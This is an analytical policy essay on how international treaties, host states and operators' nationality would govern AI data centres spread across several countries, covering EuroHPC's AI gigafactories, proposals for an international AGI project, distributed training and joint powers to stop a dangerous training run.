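The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is the nearest public equivalent to an AI developer with sites in several countries. A joint undertaking is a body that the EU creates by regulation to run a programme with states and companies. EuroHPC has its seat in Luxembourg, and its supercomputers include LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, MareNostrum 5 in Spain and JUPITER in Germany.

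### How EuroHPC shares its supercomputers

EuroHPC helps pay for the machines but leaves their daily operation to national computing centres. It signs a hosting agreement with each centre, which is a contract, unlike a host agreement, which is a treaty. EU law governs the contract, and the law of the centre's country applies to anything EU law doesn't cover.

Under its 2021 founding regulation, EuroHPC owns its largest supercomputers and shares ownership of smaller ones with national partners. As an EU body, it has the EU's privileges and immunities, so a creditor would need permission from the EU's Court of Justice to seize a machine that EuroHPC owns. National rules on matters such as fire safety and working hours still apply in the computing centre.

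The EU receives time on each machine in proportion to what it pays, up to half for the largest ones. EuroHPC allocates this time through calls for proposals, and the countries that paid the rest of the cost allocate the remaining time. If the EU paid 40% of the cost of a machine that runs for 8,000 hours a year, EuroHPC would allocate 3,200 of those hours. A researcher in Lisbon can use a computer in Finland through these calls without any agreement between Portugal and Finland about her work.

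EuroHPC needs fewer treaties than CERN because its hosts already share EU law. Its machines work separately, so losing one would not stop the others. According to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), JUPITER is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, and another very large machine, Alice Recoque, should arrive in 2027.

### The planned AI gigafactories

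In January 2026, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) gave EuroHPC the additional task of supporting AI gigafactories, data centres large enough to train and run very large AI models. In a statement published by the Council (2026), ten member states said at the time that they would not hold up the regulation but wanted certain conditions met before the call for projects.

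The call opened on 30 July. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories'*, EuroHPC and 18 member states will jointly buy computing time from up to seven gigafactories. The consortia that build the sites would presumably own the machines. Austria and the Netherlands signed the January statement but are not among the 18.

| | Lot 1, medium sites | Lot 2, large sites |
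|---|---|---|
| Projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| EU money per project, phase one | Up to 100 million euros | Up to 200 million euros |
| Additional EU money per project, phase two | Up to 400 million euros | Up to 800 million euros |
| Deadline for bids, as of late November 2026 | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

The participating states match the EU's money. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* explains that sites must also add chips between the phases. A medium site must start with at least as many advanced AI chips as Europe's most powerful existing AI factory, a type of smaller EuroHPC facility, and then triple its capacity.

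A gigafactory can have sites in several member states. Its consortium would choose a coordinator to sign the hosting agreement with EuroHPC. The coordinator must have its headquarters in the EU, and people or firms established there must control it. Each government contributes only to the part of a gigafactory on its own territory, so a project in four countries would need money from four national budgets.

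This has already delayed the deadline for large sites. Both lots originally closed on 12 November. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said member states had asked for more time to organize funding and contracts, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). EuroHPC moved the large-site deadline to 3 December and later to 30 December. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the Commission still plans to choose the winners in early 2027 and start construction that year.

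The funding is also uncertain. The EU would contribute at most 1 billion euros in total for phase one and 4 billion for phase two. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* says that only the first billion is available now and that the rest depends on an EU budget the member states have not yet agreed on. It also reports that some in the industry doubt enough companies want to rent computers to train their own models.

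Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the chips will still be American. The rule on who controls the coordinator therefore does not free the sites from American export controls.

### Private developers across borders

A group of companies plans an AI gigafactory spread across four countries. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* lists sites in Oulu in Finland, the Tallinn region in Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia and a place in Sweden that the group has not yet chosen. The group wants to use several sources of clean electricity and depend less on any one site or supplier. The project is still only a bid, and the group would mainly rent out computers to others.

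In 2025, OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, announced plans to use data centres in Abilene, Texas, in Abu Dhabi and near Narvik in Norway. A joint venture between Nscale, a British cloud company, and Aker, a Norwegian investor, was to own the Norwegian site, with OpenAI as a customer. Norway would have authority over the building, but the United Kingdom and the United States could also make demands on the companies involved.

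### Jurisdiction through the operator

Besides territoriality, international law recognizes the principle of nationality, which lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. A government can therefore have legal authority over a data centre in another country if one of its own companies operates it.

Suppose an American cloud company runs a data centre in the Netherlands for a Dutch AI developer. The United States could order the company's headquarters to hand over records of the developer's chip use or to cut off its access. The CLOUD Act of 2018 already lets the United States demand data that American providers hold abroad. The company could comply remotely, without any American official entering the Netherlands, so a rule like CERN's on police entry would not prevent this. But EU or Dutch law might forbid the company to obey, and it would then have to choose which law to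 break.

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many data centres outside the United States such claims could reach. The lead author works at RAND, an American research institute. To find projects, the researchers first asked an AI search tool the same question about each of 193 countries, and they checked the results by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth 360 billion dollars in total. They recorded who operated each project and used its investment value as a rough measure of its computing capacity.

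| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Company from the host country, if not the US or China | 10% | 11% |
| Company from another country | 12% | Close to zero |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies operate fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these tend to be expensive. Projects run by American companies made up 56% of the value of those described as being for AI.

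Richardson and colleagues combined the 48% with an estimate that the United States itself has 54% of the world's computing capacity. If American companies operate 48% of the other 46%, the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the total:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

This estimate is rough. The 54% comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, the very large ones run by cloud companies, so it may not represent all computing capacity. The calculation also counts every project without a known operator as not run by an American company. If those projects resembled the others, the American share of the value abroad would be about 75%, not 48%. But China publishes little about its data centres, so the sample probably misses many that American companies do not run. The search was for "sovereign compute projects" and partnerships with large companies, which may have favoured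 prominent projects with American partners.

The data end in the third quarter of 2024, so the study misses projects announced since. It also counts planned data centres that may never open. It supports the general finding that hosting a data centre does not guarantee a country control over it, but its percentages are a poor guide to late 2026.

A legal claim also gives a state less power than actual control would. Richardson and colleagues note that the result of a claim depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. The United States would probably have to negotiate with the host before regularly using such claims.

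An international organization has no nationality, so this kind of jurisdiction does not reach it directly. The jurisdiction does apply through a company that the organization hires to run its computers.

### Where three proposals would put the computers

Proposals for an international AI laboratory differ on how widely to spread its computers. The case for a few large sites is mainly technical. In *CERN for AI*, written in 2024 for the think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues propose a European laboratory with one talent hub, where the researchers would work, and one to five compute hubs.

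A single talent hub lets good AI researchers, who are scarce, work together and learn from one another. It should be in a city that attracts foreigners and has good transport. The computers can be elsewhere, because they mainly need space, reliable clean electricity and fast data connections. Juijn and colleagues estimate that 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, with buildings, staff and energy, would cost about 31.5 billion euros over three years.

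AI chips constantly exchange results during training, so placing them far apart makes training harder and more expensive. How much depends on the network and the training method. One argument against giving every participating country a share of the chips is that long distances would slow this exchange too much. That argument was probably too strong even in 2024, because Google had reported in 2023 that it trained its Gemini Ultra model in several data centres at once.

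Governments may also be unwilling to pay billions for a laboratory in other countries. EuroHPC plans to spread its gigafactories over at least seven member states, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026). Juijn and colleagues instead propose sharing the research, remote access to the models and other benefits. A follow-up, the International Center for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, suggests that host countries could pay more, for example by financing their own infrastructure.

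The follow-up recommends a joint undertaking like EuroHPC over a treaty organization like CERN, because negotiating a treaty would take too long. EuroHPC was operating ten months after it was proposed. But it had trouble recruiting specialists and had only 36 staff by the end of 2023, so the follow-up also recommends giving the new body more freedom over hiring and pay.

The philosopher William MacAskill has a political reason for spreading the computers across several countries. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international satellite organization. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands,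 Japan, South Korea and Germany.

Half the computing capacity would be in the United States and half in the other founding states. MacAskill thinks the American half would make the project more attractive to Washington. He also expects electricity to be cheaper there, and new power supplies easier to build. The risk is that the United States could take over the data centres once the project had built AGI. He proposes two safeguards:

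- The data centres would have kill switches that the leaders of all the founding members could use.
- If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founding member a part. Decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine.

The kill switch and the encryption of model weights would both be hard to make reliable. A government with troops around a data centre might disconnect the kill switch before anyone else could use it, and the proposal does not specify whether one leader could use the switch alone. Encryption protects stored weights, but current chips generally have to decrypt them to train or run a large model. Whoever controls a working site could try to copy the weights then.

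The project would also hire one or more companies to develop the AI. MacAskill gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. The United States would have jurisdiction over Anthropic and OpenAI because they are American companies, and over Google DeepMind through its American parent company. It would have this jurisdiction at the foreign sites too, so placing half the computers abroad would limit American control less than it seems.

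MacAskill calls the specifics "almost certainly off-base". His main worries include bureaucracy and the concentration of power in a single project. He also accepts that a project with more participants could be harder to keep secure than an American one.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, is more flexible about location. The project he describes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* would pool many countries' and companies' resources, but could be "physically decentralized". The partners would first develop secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety, and only then combine their resources to build much more capable models. Some training runs would be spread over several data centres.

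Brundage wants to separate control of the computers from their location. A few data centres could do the training while many countries decided how the AI should behave and how much risk to accept. He cites CERN, whose Council decides collectively about machines in two countries, as an example. The comparison is weaker in a crisis, because France and Switzerland have little reason to seize a particle accelerator, while a host country might gain a lot by seizing advanced AI.

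His answer is to make the data centres so secure that removing the weights would require a visible series of decisions by many people. That would help against spies and disloyal staff, but it has not been tested against a host government. He admits that he has no full answer to distrust between the United States and China either.

### A training run in three countries

None of these proposals settles whose law would apply to a training run in several countries. To see how far CERN's rules would help, suppose an international organization trains one model in states A, B and C over 90 days. Each site has 60,000 chips. The run uses 45,000 chips in A (45% of the run's total), 35,000 in B (35%) and 20,000 in C (20%). The remaining chips run older models that answer users' questions. Each site trains on different data and regularly combines its results with the others', so each holds a full copy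 of the weights.

CERN's predominant-share rule works because, with two countries, one does most of the work unless their shares are equal. Here, no country has a majority. The treaty could apply the law of the country with the largest share, but A's law would then govern a run with 55% of its work in other countries.

Even the largest share depends on what the organization measures:

| Measure | A | B | C |
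|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at the start | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Computing done, if B's chips are 1.5 times as fast | 38% | 45% | 17% |
| Use of chips over 90 days, if a third of the run's chips are in A after day 30 | 37% | 43% | 20% |

In the last row, the organization moves about 11,700 chips' worth of work from A to B after 30 days, perhaps because electricity in A has become expensive. Software could make this change in minutes because B already has the weights and enough chips, whereas a cleaning company at CERN has to work where the buildings are.

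The organization could fix the applicable law before each training run, as CERN does before it awards a contract. But it could then forecast that most of the work would take place in the state with the weakest rules, and later move the work elsewhere. Records of chip use would reveal the move, though possibly only after the training had finished.

Many questions can be settled without identifying a predominant share. A technician who replaces broken chips in C can work under C's labour law, and C's inspectors can check the cooling and wiring. For an engineer who works in two countries, the treaty could apply the law of the country where that person usually works, as the rules for employees of the European Spallation Source do.

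The three states would need common rules on the difficult questions about the training run as a whole, such as which tests the model must pass and when training must stop. They would also have to let the weights cross their borders freely, because each exchange between sites could otherwise count as an export that needs a licence. The European Space Agency's right to move goods between its establishments is a useful precedent, but it was not written for model weights.

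### What a joint safety regulator would have to decide

The joint radiation agreement between France, Switzerland and CERN offers a better model for these questions than the predominant-share rule. The organization would write one safety file for the run, and the authorities of A, B and C would certify it together. Their treaty would have to be more precise than CERN's on several points:

- **Changes that need approval.** Instead of referring only to significant effects on safety, as CERN's agreement does, the treaty could set limits, such as 10% more computing than planned or giving the model access to the internet.
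- **Deadlines.** A 90-day run could begin and end between two of the half-yearly meetings that CERN's agreement requires, so the authorities might have to answer within days.
- **Access to records.** An inspector in a data centre can see chips and cables but not what the model has learned. All three authorities would need the test results and training records, wherever the organization stored them.
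- **Orders to stop.** The treaty must say whether an order from one authority applies to its own site or to the whole run.

The last point is the hardest. If C considered the model dangerous and stopped its 20,000 chips, the organization could continue the run by moving C's work to the 40,000 chips that A and B together have outside it. If the treaty forbade this, the host with the smallest share could stop the whole run.

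Under one compromise, the response to an order would depend on the reason for it. After a fire or an electrical fault, the organization could move the work to another site. If the danger came from the model, all three sites would stop for 14 days, and longer only if a second authority agreed. The treaty would also have to define how this rule relates to each host's power to protect its own security. Otherwise, a government could call any objection a security measure and ignore the time limit.

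### Common rules for staff and contractors

If the AI organization followed CERN's rules on immunity and hired a company to train the model, many of the people with access to the weights would work for contractors and have no immunity. A government could order them to copy the weights or stop work. The treaty could require everyone with access to the weights to join the organization's staff, or extend the relevant protections to contractors' employees who have access.

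The three states would also need one standard for vetting these people. C hosts only 20% of the work but has a full copy of the weights, so a thief there could do as much damage as one in A. Urenco's partners had a similar problem when West Germany relied on Dutch vetting to protect its centrifuge drawings.

Territoriality does not clearly settle which state would prosecute a theft of model weights. An engineer in state C might copy weights from a server in state A and sell them to someone in state B, and all three states could claim that part of the crime took place on their territory. The treaty could give priority to the state where the engineer was and require the others to send it their evidence.

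As at CERN, staff would also need a tribunal for disputes over pay or dismissal. Brundage's proposal adds strong procedures for whistleblowers. These would have to protect an engineer who told the authorities of any of the three states about a danger, even if she worked in only one of them.

### What a termination clause would have to settle

Suppose C wants to leave and must give three years' notice, as the Netherlands must for the European Space Agency's site at Noordwijk. The International Center for Future Generations estimates that an AI chip lasts four years on average, so chips that were new when C gave notice would be near the end of their lives when it left.

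Juijn and colleagues assume a price of 65,000 euros per superchip, so 20,000 of them would cost 1.3 billion euros. If they lost their value evenly over four years, they would be worth 325 million euros after three. EuroAirport's minimum depreciation of 2% a year would be far too low for these chips. With a shorter notice period, the chips would be worth more when C had to buy or return them, but the organization would have less time to replace them.

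If C left, the weights would matter more than the chips. C would have to delete its copies and let the others inspect its computers, although no inspection could prove that it had kept none. If any two of the three states could decrypt the stored weights, C and one other state could still open an old copy after C had left. The organization would therefore have to re-encrypt the weights with new keys and destroy the old copies before C left. Duties of secrecy should also continue after C leaves, as they do under Urenco's Almelo treaty.

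The treaty would need a similar plan for losing the operator. If a company from a fourth state, D, ran all three sites, D could order the company to stop work without having to leave any agreement, because D had never joined one. To keep the sites running, the organization would need the right to replace the company immediately and its own copies of the necessary software, passwords and records.

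## Whether several host states weaken each one's leverage

Host leverage is what a host state can obtain by threatening to stop, seize, regulate or expel a facility on its territory. Using sites in several countries, as an AI developer might do with data centres, does not always reduce this leverage. Some of the organizations described so far can lose a site and keep operating, but others with several hosts depend on more governments.

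### The cases side by side

| Case | Host states | Can the sites replace one another? | Who can stop the work alone? | What withdrawal would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 2 | No, for the Large Hadron Collider | Either host | Special rules for the site could lapse; losing either part of the ring would stop the collider |
| EuroAirport | 1, with a Swiss sector | No, there is only one site | France | France would keep the airport but owe Switzerland compensation if France withdrew |
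| European Space Agency | 7, with Poland to follow | Partly | No host | The agency could lose a centre, with most disruption at Darmstadt or Noordwijk |
| SKA Observatory | 3 | No, the telescopes observe different frequencies | No host, but South Africa and Australia can each stop one telescope | The other telescope could continue |
| European Spallation Source | 2 | No | Sweden | Losing the Swedish site would end neutron production; the Danish centre could legally stay if Denmark left |
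| Urenco | 4 | Largely | No host can stop all enrichment, but three governments can each block exports | The remaining governments would have to negotiate |
| EuroHPC | At least 4 | Largely | No host | Researchers could lose time on one machine |

Extending into France did not make CERN less dependent on Switzerland. Either host can stop the Large Hadron Collider, and a third government could too if the ring also crossed Italy. Finland, by contrast, could not demand much in return for keeping the LUMI supercomputer open, because EuroHPC's other supercomputers would keep running.

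Having several host states weakens each one's leverage if the organization can replace one site with another, but if it needs every site, each host has a veto. The SKA Observatory is an intermediate case, because each telescope's host has strong leverage over part of the science and none over the rest.

A treaty can give a host state a veto that its site alone would not. Urenco's plants are largely interchangeable, but the Dutch, British and German governments can each block its exports. In the dispute over fuel for Brazil, the Dutch veto was weaker than it looked because the other partners could manage without the Dutch plant. At Eurodif, Iran had neither a plant nor a veto, so its shares gave it little leverage.

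### How many hosts could stop a project

A blocking group is the smallest set of host states that could stop the work by withdrawing together. Its size depends on how the project divides its compute (the chips and data centres it uses) among them and how much of that compute is spare. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

An AI project has 100 units of compute and needs 70 to finish a training run on time, so it can lose up to 30.

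| Division of the 100 units | Smallest blocking group |
|---|---|
| One host | That host |
| Two hosts with 50 each | Either host |
| Three hosts with about 33 each | Any one host |
| Four hosts with 25 each | Any two hosts |
| Ten hosts with 10 each | Any four hosts |
| United States with 50, eight others with 6.25 each | The United States alone, or five of the others without it |

A project with two or three equal hosts is more vulnerable than a project with one, because any one of the host governments can stop it alone. With four equal hosts, the run continues if one leaves, because 75 of the 100 units remain, but it stops if two leave and only 50 remain.

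No single host can stop the project as long as no site is larger than the project's spare capacity. If the four-host project needed 80 units instead of 70, it could lose only 20, and any one host could again stop it. Weakening each host's leverage this way therefore costs money, because the project has to buy spare chips, although they can do less urgent work in the meantime.

The last row follows the division that MacAskill proposed for Forethought. If the United States left, the project would have 50 units. If four of the smaller hosts left together, it would have 75, but a fifth departure would reduce this to 68.75.

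The project's operating rules can change these results completely. If any of the nine members could use a kill switch to shut down all the data centres, each would have a veto, even those with 6.25 units. The project would then be as easy to stop as if every site were essential.

Under MacAskill's two-thirds rule for decrypting the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), four of the nine members are needed to block decryption. Four small hosts could therefore keep the weights locked, even though withdrawing their computers would not stop the training. The United States could stop the training by withdrawing its computers, but the other eight members could still decrypt the weights without its agreement.

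He would also give the United States 52% of the votes. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founding members. The United States could therefore block deployment wherever the computers were.

### More hosts mean more chances of theft

But spreading the sites raises the risk of theft, because each additional site with a full copy of the weights is another place to steal them.

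As an illustration, assume that each host has an independent 2% chance of seizing the weights in any year. With one host, the yearly risk is 2%. With four, it is:

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.078, or about 7.8%

Over five years, the risk of at least one seizure would be about 10% with one host and 33% with four. Real risks would differ between countries and would not be fully independent. If one crisis led several hosts to seize their sites at once, the chance of at least one seizure would be lower than this calculation suggests, but a seizure would more often involve several sites.

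The project could instead divide the model between sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes methods of this kind, in which no single computer has to hold the whole model. A host that seized one site would get only part of the weights. But the training run would need every part, so unless the project kept duplicates elsewhere, each host could stop it, which replaceable sites were meant to prevent.

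### Can distant sites train one model?

These examples hold only if the remaining sites can take over a lost site's work. Whether they can for frontier models, the most advanced at a given time, depends on how closely the sites must work together during training.

Developers already have a practical reason to use several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) puts the power needs of the largest training runs at well above 100 megawatts and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much electricity. Several AI companies were already splitting runs across data centres, and OpenAI confirmed doing so for GPT-4.5, according to the notes in *multicluster training*.

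Microsoft has linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to work on the same training job. The sites are about 700 miles apart, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Launches 'World's First AI Superfactory'*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that all the chips have to update the model at the same time, so one slow part delays the rest.

If a government closed one site during such a run, the other sites would have to stop too, at least until engineers restarted from a saved copy without the closed site. The host could cause an expensive interruption, but it could prevent the run from finishing only if the remaining sites were too small.

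Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) adds that the network can assign different kinds of work to different sites, such as initial training, later refinement and generating synthetic training data. This makes it easier to move work away from a difficult host. However, a host whose site does the most tightly connected work may have more leverage than its share of the chips suggests.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines a much larger hypothetical training run, which would use 10 gigawatts across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. The sites would exchange results about every five seconds, and each exchange would take roughly 220 milliseconds. A run that takes 100 days at a single site would take at most five days longer when spread across all 23.

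A network of that length could also connect several European countries, but crossing an ocean would be harder. Each link would need about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable.

Google DeepMind has tested a training method that needs much less communication. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) across four regions of the United States, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains for a while without waiting for the others. A central program, called the syncer, then combines their changes.

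*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes how a training run can survive the loss of a learner. The syncer waits only for a minimum number of learners to report, then updates the model without the rest. With M learners and a minimum of K, it takes M − K + 1 absences to stop the updates. If four countries each hosted one learner, any two could stop the updates when the minimum is three, but all four would have to leave when the minimum is one.

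Even with a low minimum, losing chips slows the run. If a 100-day run lost a quarter of its compute halfway through, the remaining work would take about 67 days instead of 50. The host could therefore threaten to delay the run by about 17 days but could not stop it.

In DeepMind's tests, training continued when whole learners failed, and the failed learners later rejoined. In simulations with 2.4 million chips and frequent failures, the share of computing time spent on useful work rose from 40% with one learner to 80% with eight. The model trained this way averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% with conventional training.

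These results are encouraging for replaceability, but they do not establish it for frontier models. Epoch AI's example of a large model, Llama 4 Behemoth, has two trillion parameters, more than 160 times as many as the model DeepMind trained across four regions. Epoch AI also cites research on an earlier version of the method that found that going from one learner to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5.

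The tests also simulated hardware faults, whereas a hostile government could permanently keep a site and any training data stored only there, and might also control the syncer. The developer would need backup copies of the data and a way to restart the syncer in another country. Each learner holds its own copy of the model, so this resilience doesn't reduce the risk of theft.

Many developers still keep their main training machines close together. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* reports that Meta trained its new Muse Wonder models on the first part of a cluster spread over several buildings in Ohio. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power, because these are simpler to run. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* describes high-speed networks between regions as "(almost) here" but says that even optical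 links cannot remove the delay caused by distance.

The sites in the Microsoft, Meta and four-region DeepMind examples are all in the United States. These examples are good evidence that distance is becoming less of an obstacle, but weaker evidence on whether a developer could keep training if a national government ordered it to disconnect a site.

### Moving chips and moving a tunnel

A project that cannot continue without a site may still be able to rebuild it elsewhere. The chip racks, the most expensive part of a data centre, can be moved. For its 10-gigawatt example, Epoch AI estimates that the racks would cost about $150 billion, the data centres themselves $90 billion, and the network $410 million.

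*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a new building takes about 22 months to get from project approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates (before any delays from the war in Iran), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude early site planning. A three-year notice period, like the one for the European Space Agency's Dutch centre, would usually be long enough for this in the first three countries but not in Germany.

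Phillips-Robins and colleagues also modelled the cost of opening late. For a 100-megawatt American data centre worth about 10 billion dollars over its life, a three-month delay costs about 178 million dollars and a one-year delay about 550 million. If a second year cost as much as the first, a developer waiting two years for a new building would lose about 1.1 billion, far more than one that moved into a spare building within three months. These figures are a rough guide to the cost of moving, because the model does not cover transport or the loss of existing customers.

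CERN has no comparable option for its ring. It could remove the magnets, but it couldn't use them again until it had planned and dug another tunnel, which would take many years.

A host's leverage over a data centre should therefore decline as the developer prepares another site, while its leverage over a tunnel lasts as long as the machine is useful. The difference is smaller in the short term, because a government can stop chips from leaving the country until they are out of date, and a sudden seizure gives the developer no time to build another site first.

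Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that foreign hosts could gain "structural leverage" over American decisions during a dispute, and that this leverage would be hard to undo because relocating would be expensive. The warning is most convincing when one country hosts a large share of the compute and no spare site elsewhere could replace it.

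### Leverage that does not depend on the site

A project could have perfectly replaceable sites and still depend on one state for something else.

The United States has used export controls to restrict adversaries' access to advanced AI chips since 2022 and tightened the rules in each of the next three years. In January 2025, the Biden administration also limited exports to most other countries. Egan (2025) notes in *Global Compute and National Security* that these limits no longer applied by July 2025, but argues that they showed other governments what the United States was willing to do. An American agreement with the United Arab Emirates was meant to allow imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

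If four host countries all buy American chips, dividing the sites among them does not reduce the United States' leverage over the project. It may even increase it, because each foreign site needs permission to import chips. Refusing permission would take effect more slowly than closing a data centre, since installed chips can keep working, but the project would fall behind as they aged.

Other countries have similar power further up the supply chain. Forethought suggests those essential to chip production could threaten to withhold equipment the United States needs. The Netherlands, for example, could have more influence through its chip-making machines than through a small data centre.

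Spreading the sites also does little to reduce a state's power over its own companies abroad. Richardson and colleagues compared American and Chinese operators and found 26 countries with recorded investment only from American operators and eight with recorded investment only from Chinese operators. A developer that chose four hosts from the first group could easily end up with four host governments but only American operators.

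In MacAskill's plan, the United States would provide 52% of the investment. If the project needed at least 70% of its budget to continue, the United States could stop it by withholding payment, even if every computer were elsewhere. Smaller contributors would have to act together to do the same. A project can reduce this risk with reserves or binding multi-year payments, but not by moving its data centres.

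A state does not need to host a data centre to destroy it by military force. On 1 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. According to Brookings, the attacks damaged buildings and interrupted power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. Iranian state media said Iran had targeted the Bahrain facility because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

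No host agreement could have guaranteed these facilities' safety, because a host can promise not to enter a building but cannot promise that another country will not attack it. Placing sites far apart would limit the damage from one attack, but three sites within range of the same drones provide much less protection. An attack can also make undamaged sites more expensive to insure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf became 19 times as expensive, at $5 million for $100 million in coverage.

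### Whether weaker hosts mean less oversight

A host's ability to stop a facility can also protect the public. If a government discovers that a model is dangerous, closing the data centre may be the quickest way to stop the model's development. In the four-host example, one government could close its site and the run would continue with 75 units. Spreading the sites would protect the project from a legitimate safety order as well as political pressure.

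Competition between host states could further weaken each one's leverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments to speed up permits because companies favour countries where they can start quickly. Faster permits need not mean weaker safety rules, but a government might hesitate to close a site if the only certain result was the work moving to a neighbouring country.

Governments can at least find the large sites. Epoch AI points out that compute is easy to track when a few companies use very large data centres connected by dedicated cables. Training on thousands of small computers over the ordinary internet would be much harder to supervise. At the end of 2025, the largest such runs used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier runs. Their compute was growing faster, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade. For now, the main difficulty is giving someone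 the authority to stop a run at every site.

Joint control can provide that authority. The members could agree that a safety order from any two of the four hosts applies to the whole project. One host could then no longer stop the project to win a trade dispute, and the developer could not escape a justified order by moving the work. A treaty could also give votes to countries that have no leverage because they host no data centre, but that might suffer from a dangerous model.

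The hosts would still have to carry out the order to switch off their computers. If three complied and the fourth refused, the fourth would have only 25 units, too few to finish the run on time. But it could continue more slowly, and if it had a full copy of the weights, it could use the existing model immediately. The members' vote would then be only as effective as their means of enforcing it, such as cutting off the supply of chips.

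If a single member can veto the project, a dangerous project is easy to stop, but any member can also demand concessions by threatening to stop a safe one. Requiring a two-thirds majority makes this harder, but might leave the project running while the members argue. Letting one member order a short pause, as in the three-country example, would reduce the problem.

Joint control by the member states can replace the leverage of individual hosts, but only if it works before the developer can do without any one site. Otherwise, a developer that spreads its data centres across several states would remove each host's power to stop a dangerous run before the members had a reliable way to stop it together.
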